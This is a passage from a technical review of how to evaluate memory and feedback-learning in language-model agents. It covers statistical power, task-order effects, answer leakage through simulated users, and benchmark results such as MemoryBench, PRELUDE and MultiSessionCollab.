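The formula requires a known σ, which a single run can't provide, so the entries of 1 apply only if someone has already measured the variation on that test with that system. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises estimating σ in a pilot and then adding a margin, and cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs. *VitaBench* (2025), which uses both a simulated user and a model as grader, instead ran 32 trials, drew smaller groups from them at random, and checked how far each group's average fell from the average of all 32.

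Gain is the difference between two runs' scores, so it is noisier than either score. If σ = 1.5 for both, a single gain has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Even if memory did nothing, about one gain in twenty would exceed 4.2 points in either direction. Comparing the gains of two memory systems, each with its own reset runs, involves four sets of runs and doubles the number needed in each set from nine to 18. If the systems are identical apart from their memory, they can share the reset runs, whose scores cancel out when one gain is subtracted from the other.

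### Hard tasks or inconsistent answers

A system that succeeds 60% of the time may always pass the same 60% of tasks, or it may have a 60% chance on every one. Intraclass correlation (ICC) shows where a system lies between these extremes. It is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between repeats of the same task. The first system has an ICC of 1 and the second an ICC of 0.

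In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied ICC, a long-established measure, to agents. They ran most of their systems 64 times per question on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 trials on GAIA's easier levels and about 32 on its hardest. On the hardest level, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.43 with only two trials per question and 0.30 with 64.

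A higher ICC doesn't necessarily mean a more consistent agent, although Mustahsan and colleagues read it that way. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o got 6.6% right with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 got 44.2% right with an ICC of 0.63. Calculated from these published values, the variance between repeats was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was less consistent on a given question. Its ICC was higher because it found some questions much easier than others, while GPT-4o failed nearly all of them. Experimenters should therefore report the variance between questions and the variance between repeats along with the ICC.

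The two variances also show how to spend a limited budget. With n tasks and T trials of each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

For a fixed total number of attempts nT, adding tasks shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. They assume an ICC of about 0.83, higher than any they measured, but at 0.6 the reduction is still 66%. Repeating the same tasks more times is better only when the experimenter has no more tasks to add or cares only about those tasks.

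### Forty tasks, four trials each

Suppose two versions of the returns-desk assistant each attempt the same 40 test tasks four times, and each succeeds about 60% of the time. The simplest calculation treats the 160 trials as independent. Each version's standard error is then √(0.6 × 0.4 / 160), or 3.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between them is 3.9 × √2, or 5.5 points. The versions would have to differ by 1.96 × 5.5, or about 11 points, for the difference to be significant.

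But four attempts at the same kettle return give less information than attempts at four different tasks, because if the return is hard, all four will probably fail. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related results. In reading tests with several questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error up to three times as large.

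With an ICC of 0.6, the total variance of 0.24 splits into 0.144 between tasks and 0.096 between repeats of the same task. The variance of one version's average is then 0.144/40 + 0.096/160 = 0.0042, and the difference needed rises to 18 points.

That calculation still ignores the fact that both versions faced the same tasks. Pairing makes use of it: for each task, the experimenter subtracts one version's success rate from the other's, then works out the error from the 40 differences. If r is the correlation between the two versions' true success rates across tasks, the variance of the average difference is

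2 × [0.144(1 − r)/40 + 0.096/160].

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 160 trials treated as independent | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| Clustered by task, not paired | 9.2 | 18 |
| Clustered and paired, r = 0.5 | 6.9 | 14 |
| Clustered and paired, r = 0.8 | 5.1 | 10 |
| Clustered and paired, r = 0.95 | 3.9 | 8 |

At r = 0.75, the correct analysis gives the same 11-point threshold as the naive one. A high correlation is plausible because two versions of one system, with and without memory, will often do badly on the same tasks, but the experimenter should estimate it from the data rather than assume it. These thresholds are the smallest observed differences that count as significant. A true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large for the test to detect it 80% of the time, which is about 14 points at r = 0.8.

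Pairing and repetition work best together. In Wang's calculation for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to stand out from chance if each answers once and the analysis ignores the pairing. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repetition can only help so much, because it doesn't reduce the variance between tasks. In a similar calculation with 198 questions, Miller found that going from one answer per question to ten lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even with unlimited answers per question, it would stay above 6 points.

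### Why the whole sequence is the unit to repeat

The calculation so far suits systems that start each task afresh. In a memory run, the notes from session 3 are still there in session 40. An assistant that works out the photo rule early will do better on every kettle, shaver and lamp that follows, while one that draws the wrong conclusion may fail them all. The 60 sessions in one run are therefore not independent observations of how well the system learns.

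Even a little luck shared by all the sessions in a run makes their average score much less precise. Suppose 5% of the variance in session scores comes from things that affect the whole run. The variance of a 60-session average is then 1 + 59 × 0.05, or nearly four, times what it would be if the sessions were independent, so the 60 sessions carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. However long the sequence gets, it can never carry more information than 20 independent sessions. To get more, the experimenter has to empty the memory and run the whole sequence again.

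Each trial should also follow its own practice sequence when the test tasks come after practice and the memory is frozen. Four trials with one frozen memory show how well that memory works, but not how well a memory from another practice sequence would work.

A sound design pairs every memory run with a reset run on the same tasks, in the same order, with the same instructions for the simulated user. Each pair uses a different task order and gives one gain. Suppose five pairs give gains of 9, 2, 11, −3 and 6 points. The average is 5, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 12, so 300 conversations with memory (five runs of 60) would not yet be enough to say that the assistant had learned.

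Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) match their comparisons even more closely in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. Their agents learn from a series of five trading tasks. At set points in the series, the researchers freeze what an agent has learned and test a copy on held-out tasks. They compare the copy with a non-learning agent at the same point in the same series, using the same repeat of the same test task.

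Their results also show how an average over sequences can hide rare, large losses. One method, SkillOpt, lost an average of 0.53 more than the non-learning agent, on the benchmark's scale, when unrelated tasks followed the ones it had learned from. The worst tenth of results, where the excess loss averaged 5.20, accounts for almost all of that average. An experimenter with only three or four sequences could easily miss these results.

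### Two memory methods, rerun and reshuffled

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested whether published gains persist when the sequence of tasks is repeated and reordered. They used two well-known methods for agents that do tasks on websites. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns each successful attempt into a short list of steps and puts all the stored lists in the model's input. ReasoningBank writes up to three general insights after each attempt, including failed ones, and retrieves only the most relevant insights for a new task.

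The main experiments used GPT-5-mini on three benchmarks: WebArena, with 812 tasks on sites such as shops and forums; VisualWebArena, with 910 tasks that also require understanding images; and SCUBA, with 267 tasks in business software. None of them involves a simulated user, so the results don't include the random variation that one would add. Ye and colleagues ran each method three times from an empty memory, then repeated this with two shuffled task orders on WebArena and VisualWebArena. They told the systems the true result of every attempt. The original tests had used a language model's verdicts instead, which Ye and colleagues found unreliable.

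In published WebArena tests, AWM raised the score by 3.6 points (from 32.7% to 36.3%) and ReasoningBank raised it by 7.2 points (from 46.7% to 53.9%). Those tests used different models from those in the new tests, and the ReasoningBank result covered 684 of the tasks. In the new tests, the agent without memory already solved 54.8% of WebArena tasks and 54.9% of VisualWebArena tasks. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost.

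| Benchmark and method | Published gain | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, AWM | 3.6 | −0.7 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 7.2 | 1.5 | −5.0 | −4.1 |
| VisualWebArena, AWM | – | −0.4 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | – | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

In the default order, AWM's gain on WebArena disappeared and ReasoningBank's shrank to about a fifth. Even the remaining gain may be due to chance, since 23% of such experiments would produce a result at least as large if memory made no difference (p = 0.23). After three more runs of each version, the gain was almost unchanged at 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, still above the usual 0.05 cut-off. On SCUBA, AWM lost 1.7 points and ReasoningBank gained 1.4. Synapse, an older method that Ye and colleagues also tried there, gained 3.5, so the problem doesn't affect every memory method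 equally.

Ye and colleagues suggest that both methods help weaker agents more than strong ones. Their tests with other models only partly support that explanation. GPT-OSS-120B started at 40.6%, below ReasoningBank's published starting score, and scored 40.5% with ReasoningBank. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained 7.2 points in the published results, gained only 2.0 in their tests, from 49.0% to 51.0%. With the first shuffled order, both models did worse with ReasoningBank than without memory.

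The shuffled results on WebArena are harder to explain by chance, because both methods lost at least four points in both orders. They probably did worse because the default order starts with easy tasks, which lets an agent that learns store successes early. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% after the first 150. Giving the memory writer the grading criteria, error messages and clearer instructions raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order, which was still below the score of the agent without memory.

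Two shuffles are a small sample of possible orders, and the VisualWebArena results show that the loss doesn't always occur. Ye and colleagues also compared all three orders with the same no-memory runs, which is fair as long as the websites return to their starting state between tasks.

Scores often varied more between runs when the system had memory. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across the three benchmarks, the standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the pattern was weaker with the other models, with increases in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Runs are worth repeating either way, because all three models' scores varied considerably with or without memory.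 A run over all 812 WebArena tasks cost about $25 without memory, so most research groups could afford nine runs per system.

Results differ across other studies on how much task order matters. *Evo-Memory* (2025) compared easy-to-hard sequences with hard-to-easy ones. Its baseline methods varied substantially between the two, while its own method, ReMem, performed well in both. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) reran 80 tasks in a new order, and its success rate moved from 85.0% to 83.8%, a difference of one task. That system tallies how often each stored skill succeeds, and the order of a given set of results doesn't affect the tally. But early results can lead the agent to revise a skill, which changes how it handles later tasks. A single reordering is weak evidence of stability, so experimenters need to test each new system in several orders.

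### Choosing the best result afterwards

Reporting only the best of several runs can make memory look more useful than it is. If memory does nothing and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the best of five memory runs can be expected to beat the average reset run by about 1.7 points, and the best of ten by 2.3. Reporting only the best of several checkpoints, the points in a sequence where the experimenter stops to test, has a similar effect. In the Mem0 trial, it would have hidden the later losses.

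Experimenters can also select results without choosing a run, by following up whatever stands out. In a comparison Jarmak describes, one coding set-up led another by 0.054. Much of the lead came from a single task, where that set-up was ahead by 0.300. After three runs of each set-up, the overall lead was 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the lead on that task had disappeared.

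Experimenters can avoid this by fixing the main comparison, the checkpoint and the number of runs before seeing any scores, and then reporting every run. Jarmak adds that they should also match orders and random seeds between the two systems in advance, because pairing runs after seeing their scores biases the result. If they don't know which checkpoint is best, they can use some sequences to choose it and fresh ones to measure the gain. If they compare many memory methods, they need a stricter threshold for significance, because at the usual 5% threshold, 20 comparisons of useless methods will produce one false alarm on average. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every pair of systems tested, including pairs an experimenter might prefer to leave out.

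## Tests on new tasks after simulated feedback

MemoryBench is the main experiment on whether feedback on some tasks improves a system's performance on others. Ai and colleagues had a simulated user comment on answers to four fifths of the tasks, then scored each system on the remaining fifth. Three well-known memory systems seldom beat the same language model without memory, and simple retrieval did only a little better. How strongly this counts against learning from feedback depends on how the simulated user produced its comments and what else could have affected the scores.

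### Tasks, users and scores

MemoryBench has three parts. The task provider supplies each task, any background text, and the grading data, such as a reference answer or a list of criteria. The user simulator reacts to answers on the practice tasks. The performance monitor scores answers on the test tasks, which the simulator never comments on.

The tasks come from 11 public datasets in English and Chinese. LoCoMo and DialSim contain questions about long conversations, which DialSim takes from the scripts of three TV comedies. In JuDGE, the system has to write the court's judgment from the facts of a Chinese criminal case, and LexEval covers other legal writing and legal questions. Three datasets use scientific papers, and the system has to propose a research idea (IdeaBench), spot a paper's limitations (LimitGen-Syn) or rewrite a paper as a news story (SciTechNews). WritingPrompts, WritingBench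 and HelloBench are mostly creative and professional writing, and NF-Cats has everyday questions that need an explanation.

Ai and colleagues sampled up to 250 tasks per dataset and split them 4:1, usually into 200 for practice and 50 for the test. They grouped the datasets once by domain (open, academic, legal) and once by length of input and output, counting anything over 600 tokens (word pieces) as long. All practice conversations in a group go into one memory, so a system answering a question about *Friends* also searches conversations about short stories and advertisements.

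Each dataset has its own measure, such as word overlap with a reference answer or a mark from a grading model. For JuDGE, IdeaBench and SciTechNews, which have several measures each, the language model DeepSeek-V3 uses the measures, the answer and the reference to give a single mark from 1 to 10. To average across datasets, Ai and colleagues rescale each dataset's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The group scores below are these averages multiplied by 100.

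### Templates and role-play

For LoCoMo and DialSim, which have short correct answers, a program compares the system's answer with the correct one and picks a ready-made reaction. In DialSim, a correct answer gets a satisfaction score of 9 out of 10 and a wrong one gets 3. LoCoMo allows partly correct answers, so an answer that overlaps by half with the correct one gets 6.

For the other datasets, the model Qwen3-32B plays the user. In SciTechNews, it plays a science journalist or editor who asked for a report that lay readers can follow. Its prompt includes the title and abstract of a real news item about the same paper. The model first writes an analysis of the answer, then decides whether to continue the conversation, and if so, writes the user's next message. A conversation has at most three turns. A separate prompt produces the satisfaction score that determines the chance of a "like"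 or "dislike".

These users are easy to please. About 91% of answers scored 7 or more, where 7 means a solid response with minor issues, so most of the practice conversations contain no serious mistake for a system to learn from.

### Off-policy and on-policy feedback

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Feedback is on-policy if it concerns the learning system's own answers, and off-policy if it concerns answers from another, fixed system. For example, a new assistant at the returns desk learns off-policy if it reads last year's complaints about its predecessor, and on-policy if it handles returns itself and hears complaints from its own customers.

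Off-policy experiments take few resources to run, and every system gets the same feedback. But the log never changes, so a system that has stopped making a mistake keeps reading complaints about it, while any new mistakes it makes get no complaints. On-policy experiments test the whole learning loop, but their results are harder to compare because systems that answer differently get different feedback.

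In MemoryBench's main runs, which are off-policy, the small open model Qwen3-8B answers the practice tasks without memory, and every system then stores the resulting conversations. On LoCoMo and DialSim, each system stores its own conversations instead, because it can't answer without its memory. In the on-policy runs, a system answers 100 randomly chosen practice tasks, stores the conversations, takes the whole test and repeats the cycle. Some memory systems would have needed days or weeks for this, so MemoryBench reports on-policy results only for those that could finish within a day, and shows them as curves. Nearly all the numerical results are therefore off-policy.

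### Memory systems against the plain model

All eight systems in the main comparison use Qwen3-8B, which Ai and colleagues ran with its written reasoning switched off. One is the plain model. Four are retrieval baselines, which store either single messages or whole conversations and search them by keyword or by similarity of meaning. Of the other three, A-Mem writes a structured note on each message and links related notes. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts and select which stored facts to update or delete. MemoryOS moves records between short-, medium- and long-term stores.

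The table shows how far each system scored above or below the plain model. Both retrieval columns are for the versions that store whole conversations.

| Group | Plain model | Keyword search | Similarity search | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open domain | 65.2 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −2.8 | – | −6.3 |
| Academic | 71.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −9.4 |
| Legal | 46.4 | +1.4 | +1.7 | +0.5 | −1.9 | −3.5 |
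| Long input, short output | 40.9 | +4.7 | +5.7 | +2.1 | – | −3.8 |
| Short input, long output | 75.2 | −2.6 | −1.9 | −3.5 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Long input, long output | 64.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −2.8 | −4.6 | −15.4 |
| Short input, short output | 73.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −5.6 | +1.5 |

In Ai and colleagues' results, systems with memory beat the plain model in only 12 of 47 comparisons, although the researchers write that these systems "mostly outperformed" it. That count includes the two retrieval versions that store single messages. A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS beat the plain model in only 3 of 19 comparisons. Similarity search over whole conversations did best, with five wins in seven groups, but three of those wins were by less than a point. Its win on the open domain also depends on the averaging method, because the plain model comes out ahead with z-scores, which measure distance from the average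 in standard deviations.

The plain model beat every other system on tasks with short inputs and long outputs, such as stories and court judgments. It did the same on tasks with long inputs and long outputs. In all three parts of WritingBench, the plain model scored higher than every system with memory.

The largest gain in the table, 5.7 points for long inputs with short outputs, probably has little to do with feedback. Much of it comes from LoCoMo, where similarity search scored 57.3 and the plain model 37.6. In LoCoMo and DialSim, the memory also holds the conversations the questions are about, while the plain model gets only as many sessions as fit in its input. Ai and colleagues ran the memory systems on all of LoCoMo with and without feedback. Feedback added 0.3 points for similarity search and at most 2.8 points for any system.

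The legal results are more promising. Keyword search over single messages beat the plain model by 3.7 points, and on LexEval's legal questions all seven systems with memory scored higher than the plain model. The measure there is word overlap with a reference answer, though, so a higher score may only mean that an answer is worded more like a lawyer's. In one published example, a judge is on trial for bribery at the judge's own court, and the systems have to say whether there is a problem with jurisdiction. According to the reference answer, the court may not try the case. All four systems in the example missed this, but keyword search still got the highest overlap, 0.175, and Mem0 got 0.111 after bringing in a man called Sun from an unrelated case.

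Scores may also vary by chance from one run to the next. Ai and colleagues give the spread of scores across test tasks but report no repeated runs. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), whose team shares several members with the first, reran part of the benchmark with the same base model in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. On tasks with short inputs and short outputs, MemoryOS had scored 1.5 points above the plain model, but in the new run it scored 1.8 points below. Differences of a point or two in the table are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

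### Time, fluctuation and button feedback

Two of the memory systems were also slow. MemoryOS took 15 to 21 seconds per task to store its records, compared with about 0.2 for A-Mem and less than 0.6 for plain retrieval. On long inputs with long outputs, Mem0 took 27 seconds to answer a question that the plain model answered in about two. While storing the scripts of *The Office*, Mem0 slowed to more than 20 minutes per entry, and Ai and colleagues stopped it after 12 hours. The table therefore lacks Mem0 results for the long-conversation tasks it was designed for, and Mem0's record might look better with them.

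Ai and colleagues also added the stored conversations in batches of 100 and tested after each batch. Scores rose and fell markedly between tests, especially in the academic and legal domains. The researchers suggest that specialist feedback is harder to interpret and that the systems can't filter out feedback that isn't useful. The Mem0 trial described earlier, where a gain turned into a loss as practice continued, fits that explanation. Each checkpoint was run only once, so some of the changes in score may be due to chance.

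Replacing the standard practice set with conversations that had received a "like" or a "copy" click changed little. In the academic domain, every system with memory scored below the plain model. In the legal domain, liked conversations helped five of seven systems, and keyword search over single messages scored 50.2, almost the same as its 50.1 with the standard practice set. Perhaps the systems benefited from examples of good legal answers rather than from the criticism.

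Ai and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, in which they trained small sets of added weights on first answers that users had liked or copied. Training on 221 liked legal answers raised the score by 2.0 points, and training on 737 copied ones raised it by 1.8. In the academic domain, scores rose or fell by at most 0.4 points. Fine-tuning was thus less risky than most of the memory systems, but it didn't beat the best retrieval baseline on liked legal conversations.

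Larger base models benefited more from the stored conversations. Across the three domains, memory beat the plain model in 6 of 20 comparisons with Qwen3-8B and in 11 of 20 with Qwen3-32B. With Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters, the four retrieval baselines gained 3.2 to 4.7 points in the legal domain, while A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS all scored slightly below the plain model. The choice of model to simulate the user mattered less. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Mistral as the simulated user changed no legal score by more than 1.2 points.

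### Two checks on the simulated feedback

In the first check, professional annotators wrote feedback for 200 practice tasks, and nine other people compared it with the simulated feedback, with three judging each pair. Each kind of feedback won half the comparisons on naturalness, and agreement between the judges was barely above chance (kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The simulated feedback won 59.5% of comparisons on relevance and 59% overall.

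So the simulator writes comments that could be mistaken for a person's. The check is weaker evidence that real users would raise the same points, because the annotators also worked from the grading criteria and didn't need the answer themselves.

The second check tested whether the feedback was useful. The plain model answered a question, had up to three turns of conversation with the simulated user, and then answered the same question again with the whole conversation in its input. Most scores rose. On JuDGE's 2,505 cases, the F1 score for naming criminal charges, which penalises both missed and wrong charges, rose from 92.1% to 95.5%. Creative writing scores in WritingBench rose from 5.35 to 6.74 out of 10. A few results barely changed, and SciTechNews articles became harder to read.

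A better second answer shows that the conversation contained something useful for that question. It can't show that the model would do better on new questions, since a comment such as "you left out the theft charge" helps only with the case it refers to. The extra drafts might also explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison with a model that revised without feedback.

The writing scores are also inconsistent with the main experiment. The creative-writing score before feedback was 5.35 in this check, but the plain model scored 6.69 without feedback in the main experiment. The academic and legal parts of WritingBench also had starting scores more than a point lower in this check. The check used all the tasks and the main experiment used only a fifth, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. In all three parts, the score after feedback is close to the plain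 model's score without feedback in the main experiment.

A third experiment gives more reason to doubt the large improvements. Ai and colleagues let five systems store the practice conversations, then asked them the practice questions again. Memory raised scores in only 6 of 15 comparisons, by at most 1.0 point. The baselines that store whole conversations index them by the original question, so they should have found the right one easily. Yet in every domain they scored within a point of the model without memory.

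These systems hardly benefited from feedback even when they were asked the same question again, so they had little to carry over to new questions. Their failure on the test tasks shows that they used the stored conversations badly, but it doesn't show that lessons from feedback can't transfer to new tasks.

### How answers leak through feedback

MemoryBench's simulated user has the reference answer, so its comments can reveal that answer. For example, a simulated customer at the returns desk might say that the assistant should have asked for a photo of the serial number, while a real customer would complain that the parcel came back. The system would then improve by copying the answer, which it would have to work out for itself with real customers.

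To prevent one form of leakage, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, require that memory be written from past experience alone, without access to the later task. Otherwise a gain may show only that "a model can be told an answer and copy it forward". Yang and colleagues enforce this rule in their software and plant violations to check that the software catches them.

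MemoryBench's main test follows the rule, because the systems store their records before any test question arrives and the simulator comments only on practice tasks. The two experiments that repeat a question carry a greater risk of leaking the answer, because the simulator has already read it. In JuDGE, for example, the simulator could have named the missing charge.

Information may still leak from practice into the main test in subtler ways. The simulated user and the grader often use the same criteria, so feedback on one news story can reveal how the next will be graded. Part of this is legitimate, since such systems are meant to learn preferences such as a user's wish for plain language. But the gain might disappear with users who want something the grader doesn't measure. LoCoMo has about 200 questions about each conversation, and a random split puts some in practice and others in the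 test, so an answer confirmed in practice can help with a test question about the same events.

An experimenter could measure the leakage by rerunning the simulator without the reference answers. If the systems still improve on new tasks, they learned from what an ordinary user could have told them.

### Other flaws that could inflate or hide a gain

MemoryBench does not test systems that store the same practice conversations with the user's comments removed. The plain model is given no past conversations, so any advantage over it could come from the example questions and answers rather than the user's comments. This could make feedback look more useful than it is, most likely in the legal results.

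The grading could understate or overstate improvement. A model that combines several measures into one whole-number score from 1 to 10 may miss a small improvement, and it may give higher scores to answers that are longer or more polished but no more correct.

Off-policy logs can hide a gain if the system no longer makes the mistakes they record. This is a modest problem in the main runs, because the log comes from Qwen3-8B, the same model every system uses. The problem is larger for Qwen3-32B, which also had to learn from the smaller model's conversations. *AMemGym* (2026), a test in which systems talk directly to simulated users, argues for on-policy testing in general and criticises nearly all earlier memory benchmarks for relying on fixed data.

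Records from other models can help a system. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills written from several models' work records led to 73.1% accuracy on test tasks, 13.7 points more than skills from the best single model, though those tasks involved no user feedback. Wang and colleagues point out that such records can also make feedback look more effective than it is, because a system that studies a stronger model's answers may improve by imitating them without learning from the feedback.

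Learning is also hard to detect in MemoryBench because most practice answers were already good, the shared memory mixes unrelated kinds of work, and a small model is easily distracted by irrelevant text. Systems that rewrite conversations may also lose important information. Yang and colleagues found that summaries and structured notes of past web pages helped a model less than the raw text did. Their questions test recall of facts, but the same loss could explain why A-Mem and Mem0 so often do worse than plain retrieval. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants without simulated feedback on answers, and also found that these two systems didn't consistently beat simple retrieval.

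### Later results and newer models

Wang and colleagues tested five memory systems on MemoryBench with two base models, Qwen3-8B and phi-4. The memory systems beat the base model alone in only 6 of 38 comparisons. The same practice conversations were more useful for training. Wang and colleagues' own method, UNO, turns each user's comments into short rules, has the model revise its answer to follow them, and groups similar conversations. For each group, it trains a small add-on that either answers directly or criticises a first draft.

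UNO scored 0.8 to 6.1 points above the plain model across the four combinations of input and output length. Some of that gain came from extra drafts and revisions at test time, since a version that always answers in one go scored between 0.1 points below the plain model and 3.5 above it. When Wang and colleagues put the extracted rules into Qwen3-8B's input instead of training on them, scores on the two short-input groups fell 2.1 to 5.9 points below the plain model's. The practice conversations therefore seem to contain information that helps on new tasks but that small models don't use well when it is given as text in their input.

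Wang and colleagues also ran a partly on-policy version. They trained phi-4 on half of the practice data, let the improved system talk to the simulated user about the other half, and trained it again. Performance rose on most groups of tasks. *When Classic Cache Policies Fail* (2026), which studies what records to discard when memory is full, also runs LoCoMo and DialSim on-policy, using simulated likes and dislikes as the learning signal, but both datasets mainly test recall.

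All the MemoryBench scores above come from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's leading models. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) used the stronger models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. In its tests, a model does a writing task, and a second model comments on the result using a scoring guide that the first model can't see. The first model then saves general lessons in text files that it can open before the next task. The guides reward things a model wouldn't guess, such as describing colours by their sound.

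Each model did three related tasks in each of five categories. At first, average scores were level with those of a version that got no feedback. After two rounds of feedback, they matched or exceeded the scores of a version that criticised and rewrote every answer using the guide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did 12 tasks from mixed categories in random order. On the final tasks of each category, it averaged 0.78 with memory and feedback and 0.52 without.

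Gallego reports the kind of improvement that MemoryBench mostly doesn't find. This is not surprising, since the models are much stronger and the hidden preferences leave them plenty to learn. But the sample is tiny, and the same guide produces both the comments and the marks. The system may therefore have learned only the marking scheme, though it did apply the scheme to new pieces. Gallego's comparison also changes memory and feedback together, so it can't separate their effects. Asawa and colleagues show that strong models can be tested more carefully. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and other frontier models five times per task, often with the tasks in different orders.

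## Repeated sessions with the same simulated user

Learning from repeated sessions with the same user is a narrower task than the one in MemoryBench. Suppose a returns-desk customer wants replies of at most three sentences and wants to be asked before the assistant issues a return label. Even the strongest model can't predict these preferences in advance, and they apply to every later session. A system that learns them should need fewer corrections as the weeks pass.

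### Learning from a user's edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version of this experiment, called PRELUDE. The simulated user corrects the system's drafts directly, as people do with a writing assistant, rather than complaining about them. Each round is scored by edit distance, the smallest number of word pieces the user must insert, delete or replace to get the text they want. If the system learns, the total edit distance grows more slowly as the rounds go on.

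GPT-4 plays a user with a different hidden preference for each source of text. For example, the user wants news articles to read like stories for young children and Wikipedia pages to become bullet points. The system is never told which source a text comes from. Gao and colleagues first ask GPT-4 whether a draft is acceptable, and request edits only if it isn't. Without this check, GPT-4 edited every draft, including those that already met the preference.

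Their learning method is called CIPHER. For each new text, it looks up the most similar earlier texts, combines the preferences it inferred from them into one description, and writes a draft that fits that description. If the user then changes more than a small amount, the language model infers a preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores it. The table shows the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

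| System | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all texts, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Oracle, told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. These are the best results from four versions; the worst were reductions of 22% and 59%. On summaries, the system that inferred a single preference for all texts did worse than one that learned nothing, probably because it applied a preference about one kind of text to all the others.

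Three people then edited summaries from CIPHER and the oracle to fit preferences that Gao and colleagues gave them, without knowing which system had written each summary. The total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle. The three editors did not edit summaries from a system that doesn't learn, so the test shows how far CIPHER fell short of the oracle, but not how much editing CIPHER's learning saved.

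### Twenty sessions of joint problem-solving

In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested learning from what users say they want instead of from their edits. They created 100 user profiles, each with a random persona and three preferences. One user might want short replies, several approaches with their trade-offs, and a suggested next step at the end. In each session, only the user can see the problem, so the system has to ask about it before it can help.

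The problems come from five public test sets: MATH-500 and MATH-Hard (mathematics), LogiQA (logic), MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine). Every user brings 20 problems from each set, one per session, which makes 10,000 sessions per system. The model Llama-3.3-70B plays the user and keeps a draft answer that the system can't see. Mehri and colleagues measure three things:

- task success, the accuracy of the user's final draft;
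- user effort, the number of times the user has to insist on a preference;
- conversation length, with a limit of ten turns for each side.

After each session, the system's model rereads the conversation and rewrites its notes on what the user asked it to change and what satisfied them. The notes go into the prompt for the next session, and before each reply a model picks out the relevant parts. After 20 sessions, the notes average 216 tokens, about a hundredth of the length of the full transcripts.

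Mehri and colleagues also trained two small models to write better notes. The simulator marks every message in which the user insists on a preference, so each conversation comes with a list of what the notes should contain. Each model first learned from example notes, then wrote eight versions of the notes for each practice conversation. A judge model scored how fully each version covered the list without inventing anything, and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO made the better-scoring versions more likely. The practice conversations used different profiles and problems from those in the test.

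The table gives averages over the five problem sets, with changes in task success in percentage points.

| Model | Success without memory | Change with memory | Change with memory and training | Effort without memory | Effort with memory | Effort with memory and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% | −1.03 | +3.43 | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | +1.47 | +2.71 | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.85 |
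| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | +3.12 | – | 3.00 | 2.65 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% | +4.60 | – | 2.98 | 1.96 | – |

Memory reduced the average effort for every model, though Qwen's barely changed until training improved its notes. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the benefit of memory depends largely on the quality of reflection. That is plausible, but they don't report results for the trained models without memory, so part of the gain could come from other ways training changed how the models talk.

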